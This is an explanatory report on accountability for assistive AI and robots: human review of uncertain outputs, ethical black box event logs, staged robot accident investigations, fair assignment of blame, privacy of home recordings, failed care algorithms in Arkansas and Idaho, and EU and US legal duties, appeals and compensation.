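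It is less clear how many families use the controls. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, the institute argues that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. Neither test of the alerts involved real children or parents, so the tests can't show whether an alert leads to a helpful conversation, an angry one or none at all.

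### Sending uncertain outputs to a person

In Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen*, OpenAI's head of youth and families says employees review all flagged content before the company alerts a parent. The company aims to send the alert within an hour. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Josh Golin, who directs the child-safety group Fairplay, doubts that OpenAI has hired enough people to review the conversations thoroughly. Review can prevent false alarms, but having too few reviewers could delay warranted alerts.

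*Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) proposes a more general system for deciding what people should review. Its example is an AI that rewrites a doctor's medicine instructions for patients with cognitive disabilities or low vision. Automatic checks test whether the new version is easy to read, keeps the original meaning and agrees with the patient's medicine data. A person must review the new version before the patient sees it if it fails a check, if it contains safety-critical content or if the software's uncertainty is too high.

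A clinical expert might correct a wrong dose, while an accessibility specialist checks that the wording suits the patient. Patients rate how easy the instructions are to understand. Supervisors look for patterns rather than reading every message, and adjust the rules when, for example, reviewers repeatedly correct the same kind of mistake. The system also records the reason for each review and the reviewer's decision. Jerry and colleagues have built this system but haven't reported a user study, so it is unknown how many errors it would catch.

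They chose selective review because checking everything would take too long. The work depends on three numbers:

review time per day = outputs per day × share sent for review × minutes per review

Suppose a clinic produces 400 sets of instructions a day and sends 10% for review. At six minutes each, the reviews take four hours a day. If the clinic becomes more cautious and sends 25%, they take ten. Without more staff, the reviewers would have to hurry. Jerry and colleagues cite research showing that people supervise automated systems less well under a heavy workload.

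At home, the reviewer may be an unpaid relative. Five questions a day at four minutes each would take Anna more than two hours a week, and she couldn't choose when they came. Meng and colleagues found that doctors and relatives had taken over much of the reading, comparing and choosing for people with more severe impairment. A system can therefore look easier to use when someone else is doing this work. The study didn't measure caregivers' time.

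Relatives also can't answer every question. Anna may know whether her mother has eaten, but not whether two medicines are safe together, so that question should go to the nurse or a pharmacist. If nobody answers at two in the morning, the assistant shouldn't guess or leave Ruth without a reply. It could repeat the last instructions the nurse approved, say that it can't confirm anything newer, and offer to call an out-of-hours medical line.

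## Event records and investigations after something goes wrong

Suppose Ruth's carer arrives at 9:10 one morning and finds the 8:00 heart tablet still in the pill box. Ruth says the assistant never reminded her. Anna suspects her mother told it to be quiet and then forgot, and the company's helpline staff suggest the pill box's battery was weak. Any of them could be right, but nobody can check without an event record.

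### Four ways to miss a tablet

In this invented case, the pill box sensor may have wrongly reported that the lid opened, or the assistant's language model may have misinterpreted something Ruth said. Anna may have moved the reminder later, or Ruth may have dismissed it after it played. A good record would distinguish between these four possibilities.

| Field in the record | Sensor fault | Model error | Setting changed by a relative | Dismissal by the user |
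|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder time in force | 8:00 | 8:00 | 10:00, changed from Anna's account at 21:14 the night before | 8:00 |
| Pill-box lid | Opened at 7:52 | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Ruth's words | None | 7:55: "I'll have it with my tea" | None | 8:01: "Not now" |
| Decision and reason | Cancel, because the lid opened | Cancel, because the user has taken the dose | Wait until 10:00 | Play the reminder, then stop because the user dismissed it |
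| Sound played | None | None | None | Reminder at 8:00 |

A log that listed only the reminders played would show nothing when a reminder was missed, whether the cause was a sensor fault, a model error or a changed setting. The record therefore has to include decisions not to act.

These fields still leave some doubt. Ruth may really have opened the lid at 7:52 and left the tablet where it was, so an investigator would also want the sensor's battery level and a test of the box. A change from Anna's account doesn't prove that Anna made it. "Not now" isn't a refusal, so if the assistant never asked again, the company's rule that one dismissal ends the reminder is part of the cause.

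The record should keep what Ruth said separate from how the model interpreted it. If it contained only "user has taken the dose", the model's mistake would look like a false statement by Ruth. The record should also include the software and model versions, because the company may replace either overnight. An investigator who tried Ruth's sentence on the new model might get the right answer and wrongly clear the old one. Even the same model can respond differently to the same words, so the record also needs the original output.

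Engineers can use the scores of the alternative actions to decide what to repair. Suppose the assistant could have asked Ruth whether she had taken the tablet. If the software scored cancelling only slightly above asking, engineers could make it ask more readily. If it scored cancelling far higher, they have to find out why it misread a simple sentence. The record should also include any explanation the assistant gave Ruth afterwards, so that an investigator can check whether it was faithful.

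Inaccurate clocks can reverse the recorded order of events. If the pill box's clock is ten minutes slow and Ruth opens the lid at 8:05, after her reminder, the box will record 7:55. The assistant will then appear to have reminded her about a tablet she had already taken.

### The ethical black box

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. They call it an ethical black box because they think it would be unethical not to have one. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people.

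In the draft, the record starts with an entry that identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person. Later entries can hold sensor readings, motor positions, sounds, pictures, commands, replies, and the robot's decisions and the reasons for them, such as turning left because of an obstacle. Each entry carries the time on the recorder's clock and on the robot's, in case the two differ. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording can't interfere with the robot's behaviour. When the storage is full, new entries overwrite the oldest ones.

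The draft would not guarantee an answer in Ruth's case. Most of its operational fields, including those for decisions and reasons, are optional, so a manufacturer could comply by recording little more than times. The draft also has no dedicated fields for the model version, the settings, the alternatives or the person who gave a command. Manufacturers could define their own fields for these, but investigators would then have to learn a new format for each product.

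It also suggests recording movements about every two seconds by default. A feeding robot's fork moving at 0.1 metres a second would travel 20 cm between entries, so it could hit someone's face with no record of how it got there. Recording the last few seconds at a higher rate would solve this without filling the storage.

The draft's example shows why accurate times matter. A user commands the robot to halt at 8:40:27. The later command to run again has the same time, although it appears between entries for 8:40:38 and 8:40:40. This is presumably a typing error, but if it occurred in a real record, an investigator could not tell from those times how long the robot had stood still.

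### Protecting and keeping the record

Each entry in the draft ends with a checksum, a short code calculated from the entry's contents. It reveals accidental damage, but the draft specifies a non-cryptographic method, which offers little protection against someone who alters an entry and calculates a new code. A stronger method links the entries with cryptographic codes:

code<sub>n</sub> = H(entry<sub>n</sub>, code<sub>n−1</sub>)

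Here H is a function that turns any data into a short code, chosen so that it is impractical to find different data with the same code. Because each code depends on the one before, changing Monday's entry changes every later code. A company that held the whole record could still recalculate them all, so the device should regularly send the latest code to someone else, such as an independent body. The recipient can't learn anything useful about Ruth's morning from the code. The codes protect a faulty sensor's reading just as they protect a correct one, so they don't guarantee that the record is true.

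It is harder to decide how long to keep the record. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) report in *Robot Accident Investigation* that flight recorders typically hold 17 to 25 hours of data and some car recorders as little as 30 seconds. Both are too short for someone who lives alone. If Ruth fell on Friday evening and nobody called until Monday, a 25-hour recorder that kept running would have overwritten the data from the fall.

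The recorder could lock its contents after a fall alarm, but a robot that failed to detect the fall would not trigger the lock. The recorder needs a separate trigger, such as several hours without movement or speech. It also needs to keep a record of settings for months, because a change may not cause harm until much later, but this record takes up hardly any space.

Winfield and colleagues warn that a family trying to find out what happened may depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill. Ruth should therefore have a copy of her record that she, or someone she chooses, can open without the manufacturer's permission. Investigators will still need the manufacturer's engineers to explain the record.

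### Levels of transparency

IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, sets levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 for different groups of people. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) summarises the draft standard's requirements for robots.

| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that describes how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
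| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and robot actions |
| 3 | Answers to "Why did you just do that?" | A log in an established format that also includes major decisions |
| 4 | Answers to "What would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes driverless cars whose simple recorders showed investigators what went wrong but not why. If a false lid reading and Ruth's remark about tea both came before 8:00, a level 2 log would contain both, but only the reasons required at level 4 would show which one cancelled the reminder.

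A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a pill dispenser with a good manual and no log could qualify. Winfield and colleagues recognise that the word "compliant" on its own would mislead people. They want manufacturers to state the level for every group and to choose those levels after assessing the risks.

### What investigators found in staged accidents

The researchers who developed the black box tested it in a project called RoboTIPS by staging accident investigations. In July 2022, five volunteers acted out an accident with a care robot called Pepper. Two investigators inspected the scene, questioned the witnesses, read the robot's logs and correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident. The June 2023 test used a fictional case involving a girl's robot dog and a software virus, and investigators worked out why the dog had misbehaved. The team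 didn't act out the incident itself, because the harm in the story was psychological. The investigators had witnesses as well as logs in both cases, so their success doesn't show how much the logs contributed.

A third test, from February 2024, is more informative because part of the record was missing. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers played warehouse staff, one of whom wore a powered frame that helps with lifting. In the scenario, the wearer scuffles with a colleague, who falls and hurts his back. The wearer then goes back to work alone, against his manager's advice, and a box falls on his face. He says the frame stopped responding, but the manager thinks he was upset and made a wrong movement.

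The recorder stored 12 values once a second, and at the time of the second accident they all dropped to zero. The investigators concluded with high confidence that the frame had lost power, and the organisers had in fact disconnected it. But the investigators could not establish whether the wearer had pushed his colleague. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggested that he hadn't, but a fault that day had kept the muscle-sensor readings out of the record. A shove can also last less than a second, so the recorder could have missed it even without the fault.

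The paper calls the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power loss but later accepts that a recorder fault could also produce them. Winfield and colleagues recommend a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot has power and is working. That would help, but the frame sent its data to a laptop by Bluetooth, so a dropped connection could also stop the heartbeat. The recorder should log the state of the connection too.

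Neither of the two investigators was an expert on exoskeletons, and they found the data hard to interpret. Afterwards they wished they had looked at the log before the interviews so they could have asked better questions. They also saw a danger in doing so, because a log can be persuasive even though it records only part of what happened.

These trials show the method is workable, but they are weak evidence that it would succeed after a real accident. The same project designed the recorder and wrote the accident scenarios. Carl Macrae, who led the exoskeleton investigation, had co-written the project's proposed investigation method, although nobody told the investigators the scenario in advance. A better test would give the same accident to several independent teams, some with the record and some without it.

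### When the nearest person takes the blame

The manager's theory about the upset worker was plausible, and without the log it might have been accepted. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes this kind of misplaced blame, drawing on high-profile accidents with automated systems. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. According to a summary by EPIC, an ethnography organisation, this protects the technology at that person's expense.

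An override button makes such blame easier, because a record that nobody pressed it looks like evidence of carelessness. Suppose a feeding robot's fork, moving at 0.1 metres a second, swerves towards a man's eye from 8 cm away. At that speed, a user can't count on pressing the stop button in time if the fork is within about 15 cm. An entry reading "stop not pressed" would be true, but it wouldn't show whether he was at fault.

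To judge that fairly, an investigator needs to know when this user could first have noticed the fault and how much time was left before the harm. A blind user may notice only when the fork touches them. The record should also show whether the button was connected and what the robot did after any press. It can't easily show whether the man could reach the button from where he was sitting, so someone has to examine the room and ask him.

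An incomplete record can also unfairly blame a caregiver who is far away. "Alert sent to Anna at 2:13, no response" makes her look negligent. If the record adds that her phone was offline until 6:40, investigators can see that she had no chance to respond. The company should also have to show what she could have done from another city if she had seen the alert. Liu and Liu argue that people should be responsible for control only where their intervention can affect the outcome, and that detailed records should support fair accountability, in proportion to the risk.

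*Robot Accident Investigation* uses an invented case to show how easily a user can be blamed. An older woman who has forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet falls in her kitchen, and her care robot doesn't call for help. The robot's log shows that its connection to the home's central hub kept failing around the time of her fall. The bracelet needed the same hub, so it would not have worked even if she had worn it.

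Winfield and colleagues reach this result with why-because analysis, in which investigators ask whether the outcome would have been different without each suspected cause. Yet their fictional investigators list the forgotten bracelet among the things that increased the risk. That is reasonable as advice for preventing future accidents, though it would be unfair to explain this accident that way. The robot had reported the lost connection aloud to the woman, who probably didn't understand the problem. The investigators recommend that it contact a maintenance engineer instead.

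Sometimes the nearest person really is at fault, for example if a carer muted the assistant and forgot to unmute it. Carers who expect punishment may hide such mistakes. Aviation deals with this by keeping safety investigations separate from discipline and legal claims, so that people speak openly. Copying this approach completely would leave Ruth without the evidence she needs to hold a company to account. One compromise would be to protect what people tell safety investigators but let her use the device's record for any purpose.

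### Recording in bedrooms and bathrooms

The most useful records come from some of the most private places, such as bathrooms, where people fall but least want a camera. The ethical black box draft suggests that a robot might save a picture every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day. At the file size in its example, these would take up about 2.7 gigabytes a day, so a company could cheaply keep months of them. The pictures would also show visitors and carers, who may not have agreed to be recorded.

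*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) left open what a black box should record, how long to keep the data and how to keep it private. Winfield (2022) acknowledges that the later draft is incomplete and covers only the data and its format. These questions also arise when a user dies, and *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (Sweatman, 2026) describes how doctoral student Clara Xie is asking older people what should happen to a companion robot's personal data after its owner's death.

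Short rolling storage is the simplest protection. A bathroom sensor could keep only the last ten minutes of data, overwriting anything older unless something triggers a lock. Ten minutes would usually cover a fall, but not the dizziness an hour earlier that might explain it.

Local processing goes further by having the device analyse the picture, store a short description such as "person on floor", and delete the picture. This works well when the analysis is right, but if the software mistakes a woman lying on the floor for a pile of towels, the record will contain the same mistake, and nobody can look at the picture to correct it. A sensible compromise for a bathroom is to use a sensor that can't produce a recognisable image, such as a pressure mat, and keep its raw readings for a few days.

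The remaining recordings can stay encrypted until there is an incident. Ruth and an independent person she has named might both have to agree before anyone opens them, with each access logged. Ruth would need to decide in advance who could agree for her if she were unconscious. "Incident" also needs a careful definition. If one missed tablet were enough to open a week of bedroom audio, Anna could get access to almost anything, and Ruth might reasonably prefer never to know why the reminder failed.

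### Where reporting breaks down

An investigation in one home helps other users only if somebody collects the results. In 2020, Winfield and colleagues found no equivalent of an air accident investigation branch for robots that work among people. They thought English care homes could report accidents to the care regulator or the workplace safety regulator, but doubted that either had the expertise to investigate. In a private home, a family might have nobody to contact except the manufacturer.

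Even well-established reporting systems miss a lot. Winfield and colleagues searched a US database of workplace accidents going back to 1984 for the word "robot" and found 29 deaths, but another US agency had counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015 alone. The figures for surgical robots are better because they include the number of procedures. Between 2000 and 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration received reports of 144 deaths during more than 1.75 million procedures. That is about one reported death per 12,000 procedures, although a report doesn't prove that the robot was the cause. Calculating a comparable rate for assistive robots at home would require counting how often people use them as well as how many accidents occur.

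In the UK, people can report problems with medicines and medical devices through the Yellow Card scheme. It already covers medical devices that use AI, but many clinicians don't know this, according to *AI in healthcare*, the law firm Browne Jacobson's account of evidence to a national commission. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability post market surveillance innovation* (2026) adds that respondents described underreporting and inconsistent reports.

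The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) published its recommendations in September. HTN reports that they include more regular reports on how AI devices perform, a process for manufacturers to report declining performance, and improvements to Yellow Card. These would help with an insulin pump, but less with a shopping agent or an ordinary voice assistant, which usually isn't a medical device even if someone relies on it for pill reminders.

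Users also report a failure only if they notice it and attribute it to the system. Users of the web agent that bought sparkling water rarely realised when it had made a choice for them, and blind people who blame their own photographs for an app's mistake have no reason to report it. Some of the failures that vulnerable users are least able to detect will therefore draw the fewest complaints. Manufacturers should look for these failures by testing samples of completed tasks, with users' permission.

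Near misses can also easily go unrecorded. If Ruth's carer finds the tablet at 9:10 and Ruth takes it safely, probably nobody fills in a form. But thousands of other pill boxes may have the same faulty sensor. The assistant could draft a short report from its record, leave out anything private, and let Ruth or her carer check it before sending it to the manufacturer and a regulator.

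## Legal duties, appeals and compensation

In January 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of paid help older and disabled people received at home. Many lost hours, and nobody could tell them why. The nurses who assessed them had no power to change the result, and the state agency in charge didn't know its software contained errors. It took years of lawsuits to correct even some of these problems.

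### How Arkansas cut people's care

The programme, ARChoices, pays for help with tasks such as dressing and bathing. It is part of Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Before 2016, a nurse visited each person and judged how much help they needed. Under the new system, the nurse entered the answers to 286 questions into a computer, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The software used only about 60 of the answers to sort people into levels of need, much like a flowchart, and the state set the number of hours of help for each level.

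A one-point difference on a single question could reduce a person's care by dozens of hours a month. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had been getting the maximum of 56 hours a week. After her 2016 assessment she got 32, although her condition hadn't improved. People who sued in the state courts said the new system had cut their hours by 43% on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The state said that many other people had gained hours and that the old system had been open to favouritism.

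The new system removed the nurse's power to correct an absurd result, though its aim of treating people consistently was reasonable. One assessor recorded no foot problems for a person because that person was an amputee. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who led the case for Legal Aid of Arkansas, recalls nurses saying, "It's not me; it's the computer." At one point 196 people had appealed and only nine had won, most of them on procedural grounds.

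The errors came out in federal court when De Liban asked Brant Fries, whose research group had designed the algorithm, to work out the category of Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old plaintiff. After Fries had looked at her assessment, the state's lawyer admitted that the software was using the wrong calculation. The supplier had installed a version that ignored diabetes, and had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. The Markup (2020) reports that these faults cut hundreds of people's hours. Fries disputed that leaving out diabetes was an error, since New York used the same version, but he estimated that it had left about 19% of people in the programme worse off. The supplier accepted that the cerebral palsy fault was its mistake.

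Judges ruled against the state several times, mainly because of how it had introduced the algorithm. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) describes the first ruling, that the state had not given people adequate notice. The state changed its notices and resumed using the algorithm. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the people who had sued, and ruled that they could go to court without first completing the agency's appeals. Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reports that in May 2018 a county judge barred the algorithm until the state properly adopted a rule for it.

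Federal officials then told the state that it couldn't go back to relying on nurses' discretion, because they would not approve a "subjective methodology". The state passed an emergency rule to keep the algorithm. The county judge held the agency in contempt, but the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports that the state's Supreme Court overturned his decision five to two. None of these rulings decided how many hours a person like Dobbs should get.

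Arkansas later switched to another algorithmic assessment tool. According to the local station KHOZ, the state ended one woman's help on the day it received her appeal. She and others sued, arguing that federal rules required the state to continue their help during their appeals. In 2023 the state agreed to pay three disabled people $460,000 over cuts to their care and to change its procedures, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023).

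### Idaho's secret formula

Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. It changed the formula in July 2011. Its notices gave the new amount but no reason for it, according to a case summary by Midpage (2015). One budget fell from $54,965 to $24,476, Courthouse News reports. The state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. According to a lawyer for the people affected, the officials who heard appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the formula's results.

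In 2016 a federal judge ruled that Idaho "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", according to ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. The settlement promised clearer notices, help with appeals and a copy of everything in a person's assessment, including the assessor's scoring book. The state later considered a tool whose publisher wouldn't let the people being assessed read the manual, but a judge rejected that secrecy in 2023. ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* reports that in 2024, 12 years after the lawsuit began, the court appointed a "special master" to speed things up because Idaho still had no fair system in place.

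People in both states had a right to appeal, but it was of little use because they didn't know what to challenge and the person hearing the appeal couldn't change the formula. A useful appeal would start with a notice that gives the actual reasons, and the person's help would continue until the decision. Whoever decides the appeal also needs the power to correct the software. Otherwise, a person with cerebral palsy who wins gets their own hours back, while everyone else with the condition keeps losing theirs. Arkansas officials discussed whether people who hadn't appealed had given up their right to challenge the coding error, which the agency itself had missed.

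### Who owes what under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is meant to prevent such failures instead of leaving them to the courts. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as amended in July 2026. Most of the duties fall on providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use a system under their own authority, as a care agency or a benefits office might. Someone who uses a system in their private life is not a deployer.

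| Duty | Who must meet it | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Not exploiting a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation | Providers and deployers | Anyone the system could harm |
| Considering risks to under-18s and other vulnerable groups | Provider | Those groups |
| Recording events automatically and keeping the logs for at least six months | Provider builds this in; both keep the logs they control | Authorities, which can ask the provider for its logs |
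| Giving instructions that cover accuracy and known risks | Provider | Deployer |
| Making human oversight possible | Provider designs for it; deployer appoints trained people | People at risk from the system |
| Meeting EU accessibility requirements | Provider | Disabled people |
| Explaining certain decisions | Deployer | The person affected |

Only the first duty in the table applies to all AI systems. The others apply only to those the Act classes as high-risk.

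The ban on exploiting vulnerability has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It covers a system's effects as well as its maker's intentions. To break it, a system must exploit the vulnerability, materially distort the person's behaviour, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that exploited a lonely man's age to persuade him to hand over his savings could break the ban. An agent that buys the wrong sparkling water would not, nor would an assistant that fails to remind someone to take a heart tablet because of a software fault.

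The logging duty is also limited. Logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act doesn't generally require them to include the reasons for each decision. The articles on logs give authorities access to them but don't give the user a copy. Data-protection law may still entitle users to see personal data about themselves, but not a complete account of what the machine did.

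The duty of human oversight comes closest to an override. The people the deployer appoints must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. They also need the training and authority to do so. If Arkansas had been under this duty, someone would have had to be able to overrule the computer.

But oversight by a deployer's staff is different from override by the user. Suppose a care agency lends Ruth, the woman with mild dementia, a high-risk robot. The agency could appoint a trained employee who can stop the robot from an office across town, and the article on oversight doesn't explicitly require a stop control that Ruth can reach. If she buys the robot herself, there is no deployer to appoint anyone. The provider must still design the robot so that people can oversee it, which presumably now means Ruth, but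 the instructions required by the Act are for deployers, and she isn't one.

The right to an explanation is limited in a similar way. It covers decisions that a deployer makes using the output of certain high-risk systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person thinks it harms their health, safety or rights. The deployer must explain what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. A person could use this right to question a cut in care hours, but not to find out why their own robot swerved. The right doesn't extend to having the decision changed. They can complain to the authority that supervises AI products, or go to court under other laws.

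The Act might not cover even the Arkansas algorithm. It classes AI that public authorities use to grant or reduce benefits as high-risk, which would include AI that sets care hours. But it defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to generate its outputs, and Arkansas used fixed rules that fit on about 20 printed pages. A government could argue that this wasn't AI, though the effect on people who need care would be the same.

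### Which assistive systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use as sensitive. It can also be high-risk because it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product before sale.

| System | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI that sets publicly funded care hours | Yes | Public benefits are on the list of uses |
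| A program that controls an insulin pump | Yes | It is part of a medical device that needs outside assessment |
| A robot that judges frustration from a person's face | Usually | Emotion recognition is on the list of uses |
| A robot arm that has learned to avoid collisions | Depends | Safety law must require an outside assessment |
| A voice assistant that gives pill reminders | No | Its use isn't listed, and no outside safety assessment is normally needed |
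| A shopping agent | No | Its use isn't listed |

The July 2026 amendment narrowed the product route. AI that serves only non-safety aspects of "user assistance" or convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A pill reminder's failure could do that, but the reminder would also have to be part of a product that needs outside assessment. Smart speakers are covered as radio equipment, but the amended Act disregards assessments that concern only matters such as radio interference.

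This leads to some odd results. If Ruth has a gas cooker, a built-in AI component that shuts off the gas could be high-risk, because gas appliances are among the products covered. A similar cut-off on an electric cooker probably wouldn't be, though a forgotten pan can start a fire on either.

The European Commission can add uses to the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. It has to consider whether people can override the system, how much they depend on it and whether they are in a vulnerable position, all of which are relevant to a home assistant. But it can add uses only within the eight areas already listed, such as education and law enforcement, and help with daily life at home isn't one of them. Adding an area would take new legislation.

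The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 16 months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products, a year later than planned. A system sold before its start date generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A medical robot sold in July 2028 could therefore remain exempt from these duties for its whole working life. The right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026, but it depends on a classification that doesn't take effect until December 2027, so people probably can't use it yet.

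### Robots and medical devices

The EU's main safety law for robots is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which is due to apply from January 2027. If a machine's behaviour can evolve as it learns, its safety software must be able to record data about safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. The data is meant to help authorities check that the machine complies, and the rule does not entitle people injured by the machine to a copy.

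The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* also requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This clearly covers a feeding robot that keeps adjusting how it avoids a person's face. It is less clear whether the rule covers a robot that learned in the factory and no longer changes, though that robot could be just as dangerous if it learned the wrong thing.

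Under the July 2026 amendment, the AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) instead requires the Commission to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, logs, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents, among others. The list leaves out the deployer's duty to appoint trained overseers. It also leaves out the accessibility duty, which is a strange omission for robots that feed or guide disabled people.

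Medical devices remain under both the AI Act and medical device law. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to have clinical evidence for a device, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. It covers products intended to compensate for a disability, so a feeding robot could qualify. But manufacturers can assess the lowest-risk devices themselves, so AI in those devices would not be high-risk under the AI Act's product-based test. Where both laws apply, a manufacturer can combine the paperwork. The Commission has until August 2027 to identify AI Act duties it can safely limit because other product law already gives equal protection.

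Many legal duties depend on what the manufacturer says a product is for. One company might sell a pill dispenser as a medical device, while another sells a speaker that gives the same reminders as a household convenience. A user could rely on either one to remind them to take their heart tablet.

### Compensation when a product causes harm

The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) also rewrites the rules on compensation for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The legal publisher Chambers notes that proving this has been hard in practice, because manufacturers know far more about their products than injured people do.

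The directive makes this easier by letting an injured person who presents a plausible claim ask a court to make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence. Courts must also presume a defect in some circumstances, such as when the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered or when the product has obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect was likely. The manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise.

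Suppose the feeding robot that swerved towards the man's eye had injured him. He can't inspect the software, and he may not have seen the fork move. He could give the court his medical records and a carer's account, and ask for the robot's log. If the company withheld the log, the court would presume a defect. If the company had never kept one, it would have nothing to hand over, and he would have to rely on the other presumptions. The directive's preamble says that a court can also presume a defect when a product lacks logging that the law required. That helps users of high-risk systems, but not users of ordinary home assistants, which the law doesn't require to keep logs.

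Under the directive, a court must also consider the needs of a product's intended users, so a manufacturer can't easily defend a stop button that only a strong, sighted person could use. If a product exists to prevent harm, its failure to do so, such as a fall detector missing a fall, counts towards a finding that it was defective.

The directive covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, such as the money a blind man loses when his agent books the wrong flight. A court may also reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, so a manufacturer can argue that the user should have pressed stop.

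Going to court also has to be worth the trouble:

expected gain = chance of winning × compensation − costs the claimant can't recover

For example, a person with a 60% chance of winning €3,000 would expect to lose €700 if the case cost them €2,500. Many people with smaller injuries will therefore never go to court, even if the rules on evidence are generous. Collective claims can help, because thousands of people with the same faulty pill box can share the cost of one expert. The AI Act is now on the list of EU laws that consumer organisations can enforce through such claims, but only where the Act imposes a duty.

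### Rules in the United States

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required the government to give notice and a hearing before cutting off a person's welfare. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No* argues that agencies now keep "the form" of this right and skip "the substance". People get a notice, but the reason given is a code that nobody can contest, and the appeal comes after the harm. The article also points out that these rules take effect mostly when somebody sues, which few people who depend on home care can do without a lawyer like De Liban.

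These protections apply to governments. A person harmed by a company's product normally relies on state law, which varies, but American courts also let their lawyers demand the company's documents. Litigation similarly exposed the coding errors in the Arkansas case. De Liban told the court that finding the first error had taken hundreds of hours.

California has gone further for companion chatbots with Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026. Companies must make clear that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also suggest a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more, and recover their lawyers' fees. That makes a small claim more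 practical than it would be under the EU directive.

However, the law covers little of what an assistive system does. It doesn't require a record that the user can read, or reasons for a chatbot's actions. Adults with dementia don't get the break reminders, though they might need them more than a 17-year-old does. The law also exempts stand-alone voice assistants that neither maintain a relationship across conversations nor produce replies likely to stir emotions. An assistant that only announces pill times would be exempt, while one that chats about the user's late husband and remembers it the next day might not be.

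### The home assistant nobody has to assess

Suppose Ruth lives in the EU and buys an ordinary voice assistant that reminds her to take her tablets. The company may not exploit her dementia, and it must make clear to her that she is talking to an AI. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes that the 2026 amendment did not postpone this transparency duty. If a defect injures her, she can claim compensation. But the AI Act doesn't entitle her to an explanation of a missed reminder, a copy of the record or a stop control she can use, and she can appeal only to the company. The Act encourages companies to sign up to codes that consider vulnerable people, but these are voluntary.

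Supporters of lighter rules have a fair point about cost. According to the 2026 amendment, technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendment also extends simpler paperwork to somewhat larger companies, since most EU businesses are small. The European Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (*Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). A small firm that makes guide robots could easily spend money on certification that it would otherwise spend on testing the robots with blind people, and disabled people lose out if useful products never reach them.

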